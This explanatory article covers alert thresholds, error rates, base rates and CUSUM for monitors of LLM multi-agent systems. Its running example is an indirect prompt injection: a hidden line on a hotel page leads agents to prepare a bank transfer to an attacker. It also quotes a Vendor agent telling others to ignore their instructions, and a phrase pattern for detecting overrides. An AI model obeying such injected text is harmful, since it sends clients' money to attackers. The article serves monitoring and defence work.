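# False alarms and missed threats in real-time alerting for LLM multi-agent systems

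## What an alert is, and the two ways it can be wrong

An LLM multi-agent system is a group of software agents that work together on one task. A large language model (LLM) determines what each agent does next, and the agents exchange messages and share tools or memory. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the growing use of such systems in online services, including customer support. The agents take many steps without human approval, so operators run software to monitor them. The monitor checks what the agents write and do, and raises an alert when something looks like an attack or a breakdown.

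A monitor can raise an alert on something harmless, which is a false positive or false alarm, or fail to raise one during a real attack or failure, which is a false negative or missed threat. A more sensitive setting catches more threats but also produces more false alarms.

### Three travel agents and a poisoned web page

Suppose a client wants two days in New York for under $600. A Planner agent splits the job into tasks, a Research agent searches the web for prices and routes, and a Vendor agent proposes bookings and makes them. These three agents come from a prototype in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026), where the Vendor agent proposes bookings but doesn't make them.

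The Research agent opens a hotel guide in which an attacker has hidden a line of text. The line tells any AI assistant that Midtown hotels require full prepayment by bank transfer, and gives an account number. The Research agent copies this into its summary as a fact, and the Vendor agent prepares the transfer. Neither the Planner nor the Vendor saw the page. According to research that Wang and colleagues survey, LLM agents tend to accept messages from other agents without checking whether the sender is trustworthy, which is why one bad page can steer the whole group.

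The attack on the travel planner is an indirect prompt injection. Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LumiMAS*, a monitoring framework for multi-agent systems, test for it and for four other failures. Looping completes the list of what alerts usually target:

- Direct prompt injection: a user puts malicious instructions straight into the prompt.
- Indirect prompt injection: the instructions sit in an outside source that an agent reads through a tool.
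- Memory poisoning: an attacker contaminates a memory or database on which the agents rely.
- Hallucination: an agent makes up facts or contradicts the material in front of it.
- Bias: an agent keeps favouring some group, viewpoint or outcome without grounds.
- Looping: agents repeat a step, or delegate the same job onward, without end.

Hallucination and bias can occur without an attacker. Looping can occur with or without one, and Solomon and colleagues induced it with a malicious web server whose pages led an agent to follow one deceptive link after another.

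### From log line to response

The Research agent posts its hotel summary. A logging layer records which agent acted, which tool it used, what the model wrote, and how long all this took. The detector then turns the record into a suspicion score.

Detectors compute their scores in different ways. Solomon and colleagues train an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input, only on logs of normal runs (a run is one complete execution of the system on one task). The network reproduces unfamiliar logs badly, and the size of the error is the score. Gosmar and Dahl instead use an LLM judge, a language model that rates each message from 0 to 1 on five kinds of attack. They also search for four text patterns and check how each sender behaves over time.

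A score at or above the threshold raises an alert. Gosmar and Dahl set their thresholds in advance, at 0.70 for prompt injection and 0.50 for the other four kinds, while Solomon and colleagues chose the value that gave the best results on a set of labelled logs. The right threshold depends on how common threats are and how serious each kind of error is.

An alert is a small record. In Gosmar and Dahl's demonstration, the Vendor agent tells the other agents to ignore their instructions and book a nonrefundable ticket. The resulting alert contains the sender's name, the suspicious words, the pattern they matched, a risk rating of 0.90 from the LLM judge, and a one-sentence justification.

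Some systems put a benign filter after the detector, a second stage that re-examines each alert and dismisses those it judges harmless. In *LumiMAS*, an LLM agent reads the suspicious log and classifies it as one of the five failure types or as "benign". When a filter wrongly dismisses an alert, the system misses a threat that the detector had caught.

An explanation layer then adds the type of failure, its probable origin and a written justification to each remaining alert. For the travel planner, a good explanation would identify an indirect prompt injection and trace it to the Research agent, which first mentioned prepayment just after opening the hotel guide. It would be a mistake to trace the failure to the Vendor agent because that agent was about to send the money. *LumiMAS* uses a second LLM agent for this step, which reads the log from start to finish and looks for the first agent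 that introduced the fault.

Finally, a person may read the alert and pause the run, or a program may respond on its own. For instance, Gosmar and Dahl's Coordinator agent quarantines the offending sender and drops its later messages.

### Where the monitor sits

An alert provides information, whereas a block keeps a message from arriving or a tool call from running. Operators can set an alert to trigger a block. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that crossing a threshold may stop a run, escalate a request or call in a human. The same false alarm does different harm in each case. Whether a block can happen in time depends on the monitor's position, and Gosmar and Dahl describe three basic positions and their combinations.

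A sidecar runs beside a single agent and checks its inputs and outputs. Next to the Research agent, it could remove the payment line from the hotel guide before the agent read it, and if it raised a false alarm there, the client would probably lose one web page. But a sidecar checks only one agent's traffic, so one on the Vendor agent would receive only a plausible request from another agent.

Every message between agents passes through a gateway. The gateway can stop the payment request before it reaches the Vendor agent, but a false alarm also stops legitimate work and holds up any agent waiting for the blocked message. Inspection also delays every message. On Gosmar and Dahl's laptop, the LLM judge Gemma 4 12B took an average of 9.47 seconds per message, while checking text patterns took less than a tenth of a millisecond. They conclude that a local LLM judge on such hardware is too slow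 to block interactive traffic.

A passive listener receives a copy of everything, so it has the widest view, and it adds no delay. Unless an automatic response follows, its false alarms only take up the attention of whoever reads them. But it cannot stop anything before delivery, so even a correct alert may come too late. In Gosmar and Dahl's log, the Vendor agent posts its hostile message at 20:00:44, and the alert follows about ten and a half seconds later. The quarantine comes fourteen seconds after the message, which is long enough for an agent with access to a bank account to move money. Before it is quarantined at 20:00:58, the Vendor agent posts two more messages, one of them asking the others to get in touch for payment details.

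### Counting the outcomes

Take 200 messages from the travel planner, of which 20 are threats and 180 are harmless. The counts are invented.

| | Threat | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 15 true positives | 18 false positives |
| No alert | 5 false negatives | 162 true negatives |

A typical false positive might look like this. The client changes her mind, and the Planner agent writes: "Forget the previous hotel, she wants Brooklyn." One of Gosmar and Dahl's patterns looks for "ignore", "forget" or "disregard" followed shortly by "rule", "instruction" or "previous", so it would fire. Their four patterns flagged 50 of 500 benign messages, all of them legitimate messages that happened to contain the targeted phrases. (They wrote the benign messages to be difficult, so ordinary traffic might well do better.)

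The Research agent's note about prepayment would be a typical false negative. It contains no suspicious word, and the harm appears only when one connects the web page, the note and the transfer. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety checks for long agent runs, attributes most misses to risk that lies in the causal links between steps, and most false alarms to security-sounding vocabulary that the checker mistakes for a violation.

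Four rates summarise the table:

- Recall, the share of threats that raise an alert: 15 / (15 + 5) = 0.75. The false-negative rate is the remainder, 0.25.
- False-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless messages that raise an alert: 18 / (18 + 162) = 0.10.
- Precision, the share of alerts that are real threats: 15 / (15 + 18) = 0.45.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 15 / (2 × 15 + 18 + 5) = 0.57.

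Recall and FPR together form the detector's operating point. Lowering the threshold can raise either one but never lower it. Precision depends on both and on the base rate, the share of all items that are threats, which is 10% here.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide when threats are rare. This monitor scores 177 / 200, or 0.885, while a monitor that never raised an alert would score 0.90. F1 can mislead when threats are common, because it ignores true negatives, of which this monitor has 162. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) examined 731 agent steps, 525 of them unsafe. Calling every step unsafe gives an F1 of 0.836 on that set, with a false-positive rate of 100%.

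### What counts as one item

All of these rates depend on what one counts. Suppose the 200 messages came from 20 runs of ten messages each. The poisoned page got into five runs and produced four threat messages in each, and the other 15 runs were clean. The monitor caught at least one threat message in four of the five poisoned runs. Its 18 false alarms all fell in clean runs, spread over nine of them. If a single alert is enough to flag a run, the same monitor with the same alerts now looks like this:

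| | Per message | Per run |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 15/20 = 0.75 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 18/180 = 0.10 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| Precision | 15/33 = 0.45 | 4/13 = 0.31 |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

One also cannot calculate the second column from the first without knowing how the errors cluster. If the 18 false alarms had all occurred in two clean runs, the per-run rate would have been 2/15, or 0.13. Gao makes the general point that the rate per check does not determine the rate per task. If the checks are independent, a 5% false-alarm rate on each of ten checks becomes 40.1% for the task. Gao also argues that false alarms burden operators at the level of the task or run, since that is what a reviewer has to open or a block interrupts.

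Published results change just as much with the unit being scored. Gosmar and Dahl ran their check on sender behaviour over 100 conversations containing 957 messages. It had a recall of 0.325 and an FPR of 0.225 per message, and 0.800 and 0.500 per conversation. Demirkiran and Ernstberger rescored TS-Guard, a model that checks tool calls before they run, on their 731 steps. Its F1 fell from 0.902 to 0.719 when every interaction had equal weight regardless of length. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and one minus the FPR, rose slightly, from 0.754 to 0.776. The harmful interactions in that set were longer than the benign ones (7.29 steps against 1.65 on average), so threats made up 72% of the steps but only 37% of the interactions.

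Older work on intrusion detection often counted false alarms per unit of time. NIST, the US standards institute, treats the false-alarm rate as something to measure in a given environment over a particular time frame. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, reported fewer than ten false alarms per day on simulated government network traffic. The person on duty can use a daily figure to know how many false alarms to expect, but the figure applies to another site only if the traffic is similar.

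Even with the unit settled, people can disagree about what makes an item a threat. Suppose the Research agent reads the poisoned page and ignores the hidden line. According to *DriftNet* (2026), AgentDoG, a project that labels whole runs, counts such a run as safe. An alert on it would then be a false alarm, but an operator who wants to hear about every attempted attack would call the same alert correct. This disagreement can affect many items. In another dataset that Demirkiran and Ernstberger examined, the labels apply to the agent's next action, and 321 of the 868 safe steps come after injected text. A rule that fires whenever the marker around such text is present catches every unsafe step in that dataset, at an FPR of 37.0%.

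Recall per run also needs a cutoff time, after which alerts no longer count. In *ActBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent behaviour, one guard had flagged 11.0% of 300 malicious cases at the first step and 55.7% by the seventeenth.

Comparing figures from different studies is therefore risky. Solomon and colleagues report an average FPR of 0.267 for the combined detector in *LumiMAS*, which scores whole runs. Gosmar and Dahl report 0.114 for Gemma 4 alone, which scored single messages. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.114 per message would mean about a 0.70 chance of at least one false alarm in a run of ten messages. Errors within a run are probably not independent, so the true figure could be much lower. The two studies also used different attacks and data, so we can't tell from the published rates alone which detector would give the travel planner's operator fewer false alarms.

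## Theory: where to put a single threshold

The travel planner's monitor caught 15 of 20 threat messages and raised false alarms on 18 of 180 harmless ones. Its operator might prefer a different balance, and the simplest way to change it is to adjust the threshold. The table assigns invented scores to the same 200 messages. Its last two columns show the recall and FPR for a threshold at the bottom of each score range.

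| Suspicion score | Threats | Harmless | Likelihood ratio | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 9 | 3 | 27 | 0.45 | 0.017 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 6 | 15 | 3.6 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 27 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1 | 45 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 90 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

### Why the errors trade off

The monitor's threshold was 0.6. Lowering it to 0.4 would catch three more threats but add 27 false alarms, because some threats and some harmless messages scored between 0.4 and 0.6. If every threat had scored higher than every harmless message, there would have been no trade-off, because a threshold between the two groups would have made no errors.

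Some of the overlap arises because the detector has too little information, as with a sidecar on the Vendor agent. A detector that read the whole log might separate more threats from harmless messages. Moving the threshold only changes which of the overlapping messages the monitor gets wrong.

The likelihood ratio in the table is the share of threats that score in a given range, divided by the share of harmless messages that do. It measures how strongly a score in that range points to a threat. For the top range, the ratio is (9/20) / (3/180) = 27. Scores between 0.4 and 0.6 have a ratio of 1, so they don't help distinguish threats from harmless messages.

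### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against FPR for every possible threshold. For the travel planner, the curve starts at (0, 0), where the monitor never alerts, and ends at (1, 1), where every message raises an alert. Between them it passes through (0.017, 0.45), (0.10, 0.75), (0.25, 0.90) and (0.50, 0.95). A better detector's curve bends closer to the top left corner.

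*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) points out that a monitor can also reach any point on the straight line between two operating points by choosing between them at random. Tossing a coin for each message, without reading it, gives a recall and an FPR of 0.5. A sensible detector must therefore lie above the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If a detector's curve dips, choosing at random between thresholds on either side of the dip would give higher recall at the same FPR.

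### The best recall for a fixed false-positive rate

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave the answer that statisticians still use to the question of how high the curve can go. They looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep errors rare in the long run, without hoping to learn whether each separate hypothesis was true. Their example was to reject a hypothesis whenever some quantity x exceeds a fixed value. A threshold alert is a rule of this kind, where the hypothesis is "this message is harmless".

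Their result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma* calls the likelihood-ratio test "a most-powerful test" among all tests with the same significance level. For a monitor, the significance level is the FPR and power is recall. So no way of deciding when to alert has higher recall at the same FPR than alerting on the items with the highest likelihood ratios.

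Alerting on messages in order of likelihood ratio, highest first, always gives the most recall for a given FPR. Suppose the operator will accept an FPR of 0.10. Alerting on scores above 0.8 uses 0.017 of that and gives a recall of 0.45. Adding the messages between 0.6 and 0.8 uses the remaining 0.083 and raises recall by another 0.30. Using that 0.083 on messages between 0.4 and 0.6 instead would raise recall by only 0.083.

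The lemma applies to two "simple" hypotheses, meaning that each one specifies the probability of every observation. Nobody has such a specification for the normal messages of LLM agents. Attackers' messages are even harder to specify, because attackers can reword them once they learn what triggers the alert. In practice, the lemma gives an upper limit on the detection rate at a given false-alarm rate, and a real detector's score is an estimate of the likelihood ratio.

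A single threshold on the score also gives the best result only if the likelihood ratio rises with the score, as it does in the table. Suppose one of the agents wrote security training material and often quoted attack phrases. Many harmless messages would then score in the top range, and the likelihood ratio there could fall below that of the next range down. If that happened, a single threshold would no longer be the best policy, and the operator would do better to rescore those messages before applying one.

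The lemma does not determine which FPR to choose. Neyman and Pearson recall Laplace's question of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. The answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, and on how dangerous released criminals are. They write that mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but how to strike the balance "must be left to the investigator".

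### Putting costs on the two errors

An investigator who can put a cost on each error can calculate the threshold. Take a message with a certain score, and let p be the probability that a message with this score is a threat. Staying silent costs p × (cost of a miss) on average. Raising an alert costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). The alert is therefore the cheaper choice when

p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss.

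By Bayes' rule, the odds p / (1 − p) equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by base rate / (1 − base rate). Substituting this and rearranging gives the cost-minimising rule, which is to alert when

likelihood ratio > [cost of a false alarm × (1 − base rate)] / [cost of a miss × base rate].

The cost of a miss here is the extra loss from not alerting when there is a threat. It is smaller for a monitor whose alert would arrive after the money has gone.

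Threats make up 10% of the travel planner's messages, so (1 − base rate) / base rate is 9. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should alert when the likelihood ratio exceeds 9/5, or 1.8, which puts the threshold at 0.6. Counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 5, the weighted total of errors is 18 + 5 × 5 = 43 at a threshold of 0.6, compared with 58 at 0.8 and 55 at 0.4. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio drops to 0.9 and the best threshold is 0.4. If the two errors are equally bad, the required ratio is 9 and the best threshold is 0.8.

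The base rate matters just as much. If a miss is still as bad as ten false alarms but threats make up 1% of messages instead of 10%, the required likelihood ratio rises to 9.9, and only scores above 0.8 qualify. At a base rate of 0.1%, the required ratio is 99.9. No score in the table has a ratio that high, so the best policy is never to alert. At that base rate, alerting would be worthwhile only if a miss were worse than 37 false alarms.

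If a detector's score were the probability of a threat, the rule would simplify to alerting when the score exceeds (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss). A threshold of 0.5 would then make sense if both errors cost the same. Gosmar and Dahl's threshold of 0.70 for prompt injection would make sense if a false alarm cost 2.3 times as much as a miss, which would be an odd preference where payments are at stake. But the messages that an LLM judge scores at 0.70 may not be threats 70% of the time, so one has to check the scores against labelled messages before interpreting a threshold in terms of costs.

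### Rare threats and the precision of alerts

Recall involves only the threats and FPR only the harmless items, so an ROC curve looks the same however rare threats are. Precision does change. Out of all items, a share of base rate × recall are threats that raise an alert, and a share of (1 − base rate) × FPR are harmless items that raise one. Bayes' rule then gives

precision = (base rate × recall) / [base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × FPR].

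Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because 1% of the healthy far outnumber the sick. Most people's first guess is much higher, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson then applies the argument to a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day and ten records per event, which makes 100,000 events, two of them hostile. Even an FPR of 1 in 100,000 produces about one false alarm a day. With perfect recall, 66% of the alerts are then real, and with a more realistic recall of 0.7, 58% are. If the FPR rises to 1 in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day, and precision falls to around 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson concludes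 that a monitor is limited much more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognises intrusions. When he compared published results with his requirement, several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, although a few came close.

The same calculation works for an LLM multi-agent system. Suppose it completes 10,000 runs a day, and attackers compromise 10 of them. The detector scores whole runs, with a recall of 0.763 and an FPR of 0.279 (close to the average FPR for Solomon and colleagues' combined detector). It catches 10 × 0.763 = 7.6 compromised runs and raises 9,990 × 0.279 = 2,787 false alarms. Precision is 7.6 / 2,795, or 0.27%, so someone would have to open about 366 alerts to find one real attack. At five minutes each, a day's alerts would take about 233 hours to read.

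The other rows of this table change nothing except the number of compromised runs:

| Compromised runs per 10,000 | True alerts | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 7.6 | 2,787 | 0.27% | 0.005 |
| 100 (1%) | 76 | 2,762 | 2.7% | 0.05 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 763 | 2,511 | 23% | 0.36 |
| 5,000 (50%) | 3,815 | 1,395 | 73% | 0.75 |

Researchers often test detectors on sets with about as many harmful runs as harmless ones, so that they have enough harmful examples to measure recall. On such a set, nearly three in four of the detector's alerts are correct. The recall and FPR measured there may carry over to deployment, but the precision and F1 don't unless about half of the runs in deployment are also harmful.

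An alert from this detector multiplies the odds of a threat by recall / FPR, which is 2.73. This raises the odds from 1 to 1 to 2.73 to 1 on the balanced set, and from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 366 in the deployment. Perfect recall would lift precision only to 0.36%. At the current recall, the FPR would have to fall from 0.279 to about 0.0008 for half the alerts to be real.

By the cost rule, even with a precision of 0.27%, the detector's alerts are worth investigating if a missed attack costs more than about 366 false alarms. If it takes $5 of a reviewer's time to dismiss a false alarm, the break-even point is about $1,800 per attack, and a diverted bank transfer could easily exceed that. But this assumes that the reviewer reads the 366th alert as carefully as the first, since a true alert has no benefit if nobody reads it. Axelsson doubted that reviewers would stay so careful. There were no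 experiments on the question in intrusion detection when he wrote, but based on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, he thought most people would lose faith in a device long before half its alarms were false.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later article on the base-rate problem, analyses "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to having the operator act on every alert or ignore them all.

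The base rate is the weakest part of the argument. Axelsson called his probabilities subjective, and the figure of 10 compromised runs in 10,000 is also an assumption. It may be reasonable for attacks, but hallucinations and loops need no attacker and could be far more common. At a base rate of 10%, about one in four of the same detector's alerts would be correct. To find out which row of the table applies, an operator has to label a random sample of runs, including ones that raised no alert.

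### What tuning for F1 assumes

Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 seems to avoid the question of costs. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked out what it amounts to. With the threshold that maximises F1, a monitor alerts when

p / (1 − p) ≥ true positives / (true positives + false positives + false negatives),

where the right-hand side uses the counts at that same best threshold. In the cost rule, the odds had to exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Here a measure of the detector's own performance has taken the place of that ratio. The worse the detector, the lower the value, and so the cheaper the false alarms that F1 tuning will accept.

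On the travel planner's 200 messages, the best F1 is 0.57, at a threshold of 0.6. The right-hand side is 15 / 38, or 0.39, so choosing this threshold treats a miss as about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Nobody chose that ratio, and improving the detector would change it, even though the bank transfers would cost the same as before.

If the scores are true probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold can't exceed 0.5, and *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) also establishes this limit. An operator for whom a false alarm does more harm than a miss needs a threshold above 0.5, so F1 tuning can't give them the right one. An operator could be in this position if each alert shuts down an agent in the middle of a client's booking and the worst likely threat is a wasted search.

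Lipton and colleagues prove that flagging everything maximises the expected F1 of an uninformative detector, one that gives every item the same score, whatever the base rate. On a balanced set, flagging everything gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667. An informative detector can score lower. One with a recall of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.35 is clearly better than chance, but its F1 is 0.615. On a balanced set, an operating point beats flagging everything only if its recall exceeds (1 + FPR) / 2. For a weak detector, few thresholds may meet this condition, or none except very low ones, and a search for the highest F1 will then end at or near the setting that flags everything. The detector in the 10,000-run example does meet the condition, but its F1 of 0.75 is only 0.08 higher than the F1 from flagging everything.

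A balanced test set also lowers the threshold that maximizes F1 for a decent detector. If half the travel planner's messages were threats and the likelihood ratios stayed the same, the best F1 would be 0.84 at a threshold of 0.4, compared with 0.81 at 0.6. An operator who chose 0.4 for that reason would have an FPR of 0.25 instead of 0.10. In a deployment where one message in 1,000 is a threat, a threshold of 0.4 makes sense only if a miss is at least 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

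The problem can be worse when a monitor sets a separate threshold for each type of failure and the operator averages F1 over the types. Lipton and colleagues studied software that assigns medical subject headings to articles, choosing from 26,853 headings. After the software lost the clues that predict a rare heading, tuning for the average F1 led it to assign that heading frequently. A monitor that can't recognise memory poisoning could report it constantly for the same reason.

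### Properties that a program can check exactly

Some questions involve no trade-off. In a footnote, Neyman and Pearson give the example of asking whether a bag contains a black ball. If the sample contains one, the answer is certainly yes.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, published in June 2026, built detectors of this kind for LLM multi-agent systems. They look for four faults that arise when agents work on shared data at the same time:

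- Stale generation: an agent acts on a value that another agent has changed in the meantime.
- Phantom tool: an agent plans to use a tool that disappears before the call.
- Causal cascade: an agent's finished work rests on another agent's step that the system later cancelled.
- Tool-effect reordering: an agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one it intended.

In Khan's example of stale generation, a flight agent reads the trip date, 14 June, and spends several seconds drafting a reservation. Meanwhile, the client moves the trip to 21 June through another agent. The flight agent then books the 14th. Formally, stale generation occurs when one agent reads a value, a different agent then writes a different value in the same place, and the first agent commits its work only afterwards. A detector can check all three conditions in a log of reads, writes and their times, so it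 needs no suspicion score.

Khan used a program verifier to prove that the detectors are "sound and complete". Sound means that they raise an alert only if the log satisfies the formal definition, and complete means that they raise one whenever it does. Relative to that definition, the detectors have a recall of 1 and an FPR of 0, which puts them in the top left corner of the ROC diagram.

The proof covers the match between the detector's code and the definition. It does not establish that the log is accurate, or that everything that meets the definition does harm. Khan tested the harm by giving agents the fresh value in place of the stale one and checking whether their decision changed. For an agent that reviewed a document, it changed in all 43 cases. For an engineer agent that could also read the original ticket, it changed in 18 of 33, and for an editor agent that wrote its text regardless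 of what it had read, in none of 100. The editor and the reviewer worked on the same task, so only 43 of that task's 143 alerts, or 30%, mattered to the outcome. (An LLM judge decided whether free-text answers differed in substance. A person who checked 60 of its verdicts agreed with 59.)

The detector for causal cascades also needs a record of which steps the system cancelled and which later steps relied on them, and a plain log often leaves this out. Khan's detector instead checks a broader property, whether an agent read a value that no logged step had written. It is sound and complete for that property, but it also fires when an agent reads a harmless value that was there from the start. Logging the initial values as writes removes these false alarms.

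If a detector raises no alert, the fault did not occur in this run, but it might occur in another run of the same agents. The detectors also cover little of what operators worry about. Khan found no stale generation in 600 recorded runs from a public collection, but most of those runs lacked the shared, rewritable data that the fault requires. In a test scenario where three agents shared a workspace, stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 runs.

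Nobody can write a comparable definition of a prompt injection, because the same sentence about prepayment may be a hotel's real policy or an attacker's invention. An operator can still write exact rules around it, such as an alert on any transfer to an account that the client has not approved. That rule would catch the poisoned hotel guide, but it would also fire on the first honest payment to a new hotel, which is a false alarm if alerts are judged by harm rather than by whether the rule was broken. Khan also relies on a judgment about consequences for stale generation, and recommends estimating from the agent's role how likely the stale value is to matter and acting only when the estimate exceeds a threshold.

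### If nobody knows the costs

One objection to the cost rule is that nobody can supply its inputs. A stolen payment has a monetary value, but a leaked itinerary or a client's lost trust has no obvious one. The harm from a false alarm also depends on who is on duty and what the alert interrupts.

The usual reply is that choosing any threshold implies a view of how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, even if nobody states it. Setting the travel planner's threshold at 0.6 means alerting on messages with a likelihood ratio of 3.6 but not on those with a ratio of 1.0. At a base rate of 10%, this minimises expected loss only if a miss is between 2.5 and 9 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, a miss would have to be between 27.5 and 99 times as bad. Limiting the FPR, copying a default of 0.5 and maximising F1 all imply a similar judgement, because each leads to a threshold.

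The calculation also shows that operators need only a rough estimate of how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Of the available thresholds, 0.6 is best whether the number is three or eight. Disagreement about the number matters only when it changes which threshold is best. Operators can make the estimate by asking themselves, for example, whether they would read ten more harmless messages to catch one more threat.

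This reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it doesn't show that an operator who picked 0.6 holds those values, because they may have misjudged the base rate. Calculating the implied cost ratio requires the base rate and the likelihood ratios near the threshold, and estimates of both may be off by a factor of ten when attacks are rare or new. A single ratio also treats a diverted transfer and an endless loop as equally harmful, which they are not, so it makes more sense to set a threshold for each type of failure. And if reviewers grow careless as alerts pile up, the harm from one more false alarm depends on how many alerts they have already read that day, so the operator needs a limit on the total number of alerts as well as a cost ratio.

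## Theory: false alarms and delay over many agents and many steps

False alarms accumulate over the many checks in a run, which makes it hard to limit the total number of alerts. Suppose five agents take 20 steps each, and a detector with an FPR of 1% checks every step. If the 100 checks are independent, 63% of benign runs (1 − 0.99^100) raise at least one false alarm. The figure would be 18% with one agent and 98% with 20 agents.

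To hold the figure for five agents at 5%, the FPR per check has to fall to about 0.05%, or one false alarm in 2,000 checks. The travel planner's detector can't reach that rate. Even if it alerts only on scores above 0.8, its FPR is 1.7% per message, so 81% of benign runs of 100 messages would raise at least one false alarm.

### Correlated checks

Checks within a run are rarely independent, because the agents work on the same request and repeat each other's words. Suppose the client asks about hotel security in one benign run in ten, and the detector flags 10% of the messages in those runs and none in the other benign runs. The average FPR per check is still 1%, but at most 10% of benign runs raise a false alarm.

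Correlation can also raise the false alarm rate per run. If the Vendor agent ends every run with a payment summary, and the detector flags only that summary, the average FPR is again 1 in 100, but every benign run raises a false alarm. In general, according to Gao, the rate per run is at least the rate per check and at most that rate multiplied by the number of checks.

An operator who wants to be safe whatever the correlation can divide the 5% by the 100 checks, which gives 0.05% per check. This is only slightly stricter than the independent case requires. But if false alarms cluster, as they do with the hotel security questions, 0.05% is stricter than necessary, and the monitor will miss threats that it could have caught. A better method is to record the highest score in each of a set of benign runs and choose a threshold that few of these maxima exceed, because the maxima already reflect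 any correlation within a run.

### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

An agent that has read a poisoned page may send several mildly suspicious messages, none of which would justify an alert by itself. A rule that adds up the evidence can catch this without a low alert threshold for single messages. Statisticians call the study of such rules quickest change detection. They assume that observations follow one pattern until an unknown moment and another afterward. A good rule goes a long time without a false alarm when nothing has changed, and detects a change with little delay. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) points out that without any limit on false alarms, the best rule would be to raise the alarm on the first observation.

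The standard rule is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total that starts at zero, and after each message

new total = max(0, old total + evidence).

It raises an alert when the total reaches a threshold h. The evidence is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it is positive when a score is more likely with a threat than without one, and negative when it is less likely. For the five score ranges in the travel planner's table, from highest to lowest, the evidence is 3.30, 1.28, 0, −1.61 and −2.30. As an example with invented scores, suppose h is 5 and the Research agent sends nine messages, reading the poisoned page after the fourth.

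| Message | Score | Evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | −2.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.65 | +1.28 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −1.61 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.70 | +1.28 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.28 |
| 7 | 0.75 | +1.28 | 2.56 |
| 8 | 0.65 | +1.28 | 3.84 |
| 9 | 0.70 | +1.28 | 5.12 (alert) |

A threshold of 0.8 on single messages would have missed the attack, and a threshold of 0.6 would have raised a false alarm at message 2. CUSUM avoids both errors, but its alert comes four messages after the first poisoned one.

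*Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper on radio signals, explains that without resets to zero, a long clean spell would push the total far below zero, and an attack would first have to bring it back up. In the example, the total without resets would have been −4.93 after message 4 and only 0.19 after message 9. The last reset before an alert also gives an estimate of when the trouble began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this estimate to find where an attack starts within a prompt. The estimate is correct in the example, and an explanation layer could use it to look for what the Research agent read just before message 5.

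Operators who don't know the likelihood ratios can instead use a suspicion score with a fixed allowance subtracted from it. The allowance is necessary because scores between 0 and 1 are never negative, so without it their sum would cross any threshold in a long enough benign run.

### How much delay buys how much quiet

Raising h makes false alarms much rarer and alerts slightly later. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) restates the classical result that the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to h. For h = 5, the average time to a false alarm is at least 148 messages. Raising h by 2.3 multiplies this minimum by ten. A threat message in the travel planner's table adds 1.67 of evidence on average, so the same increase in h delays the alert by only about 1.4 messages.

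Alerting on single scores above 0.8 would, on average, give a false alarm every 60 messages and take 2.2 messages to catch an agent that sent only threats. CUSUM with h = 7 would go at least 1,100 messages between false alarms and take about five messages to catch the same agent. According to the same paper, Moustakides proved in 1986 that no rule with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, if one knows both distributions.

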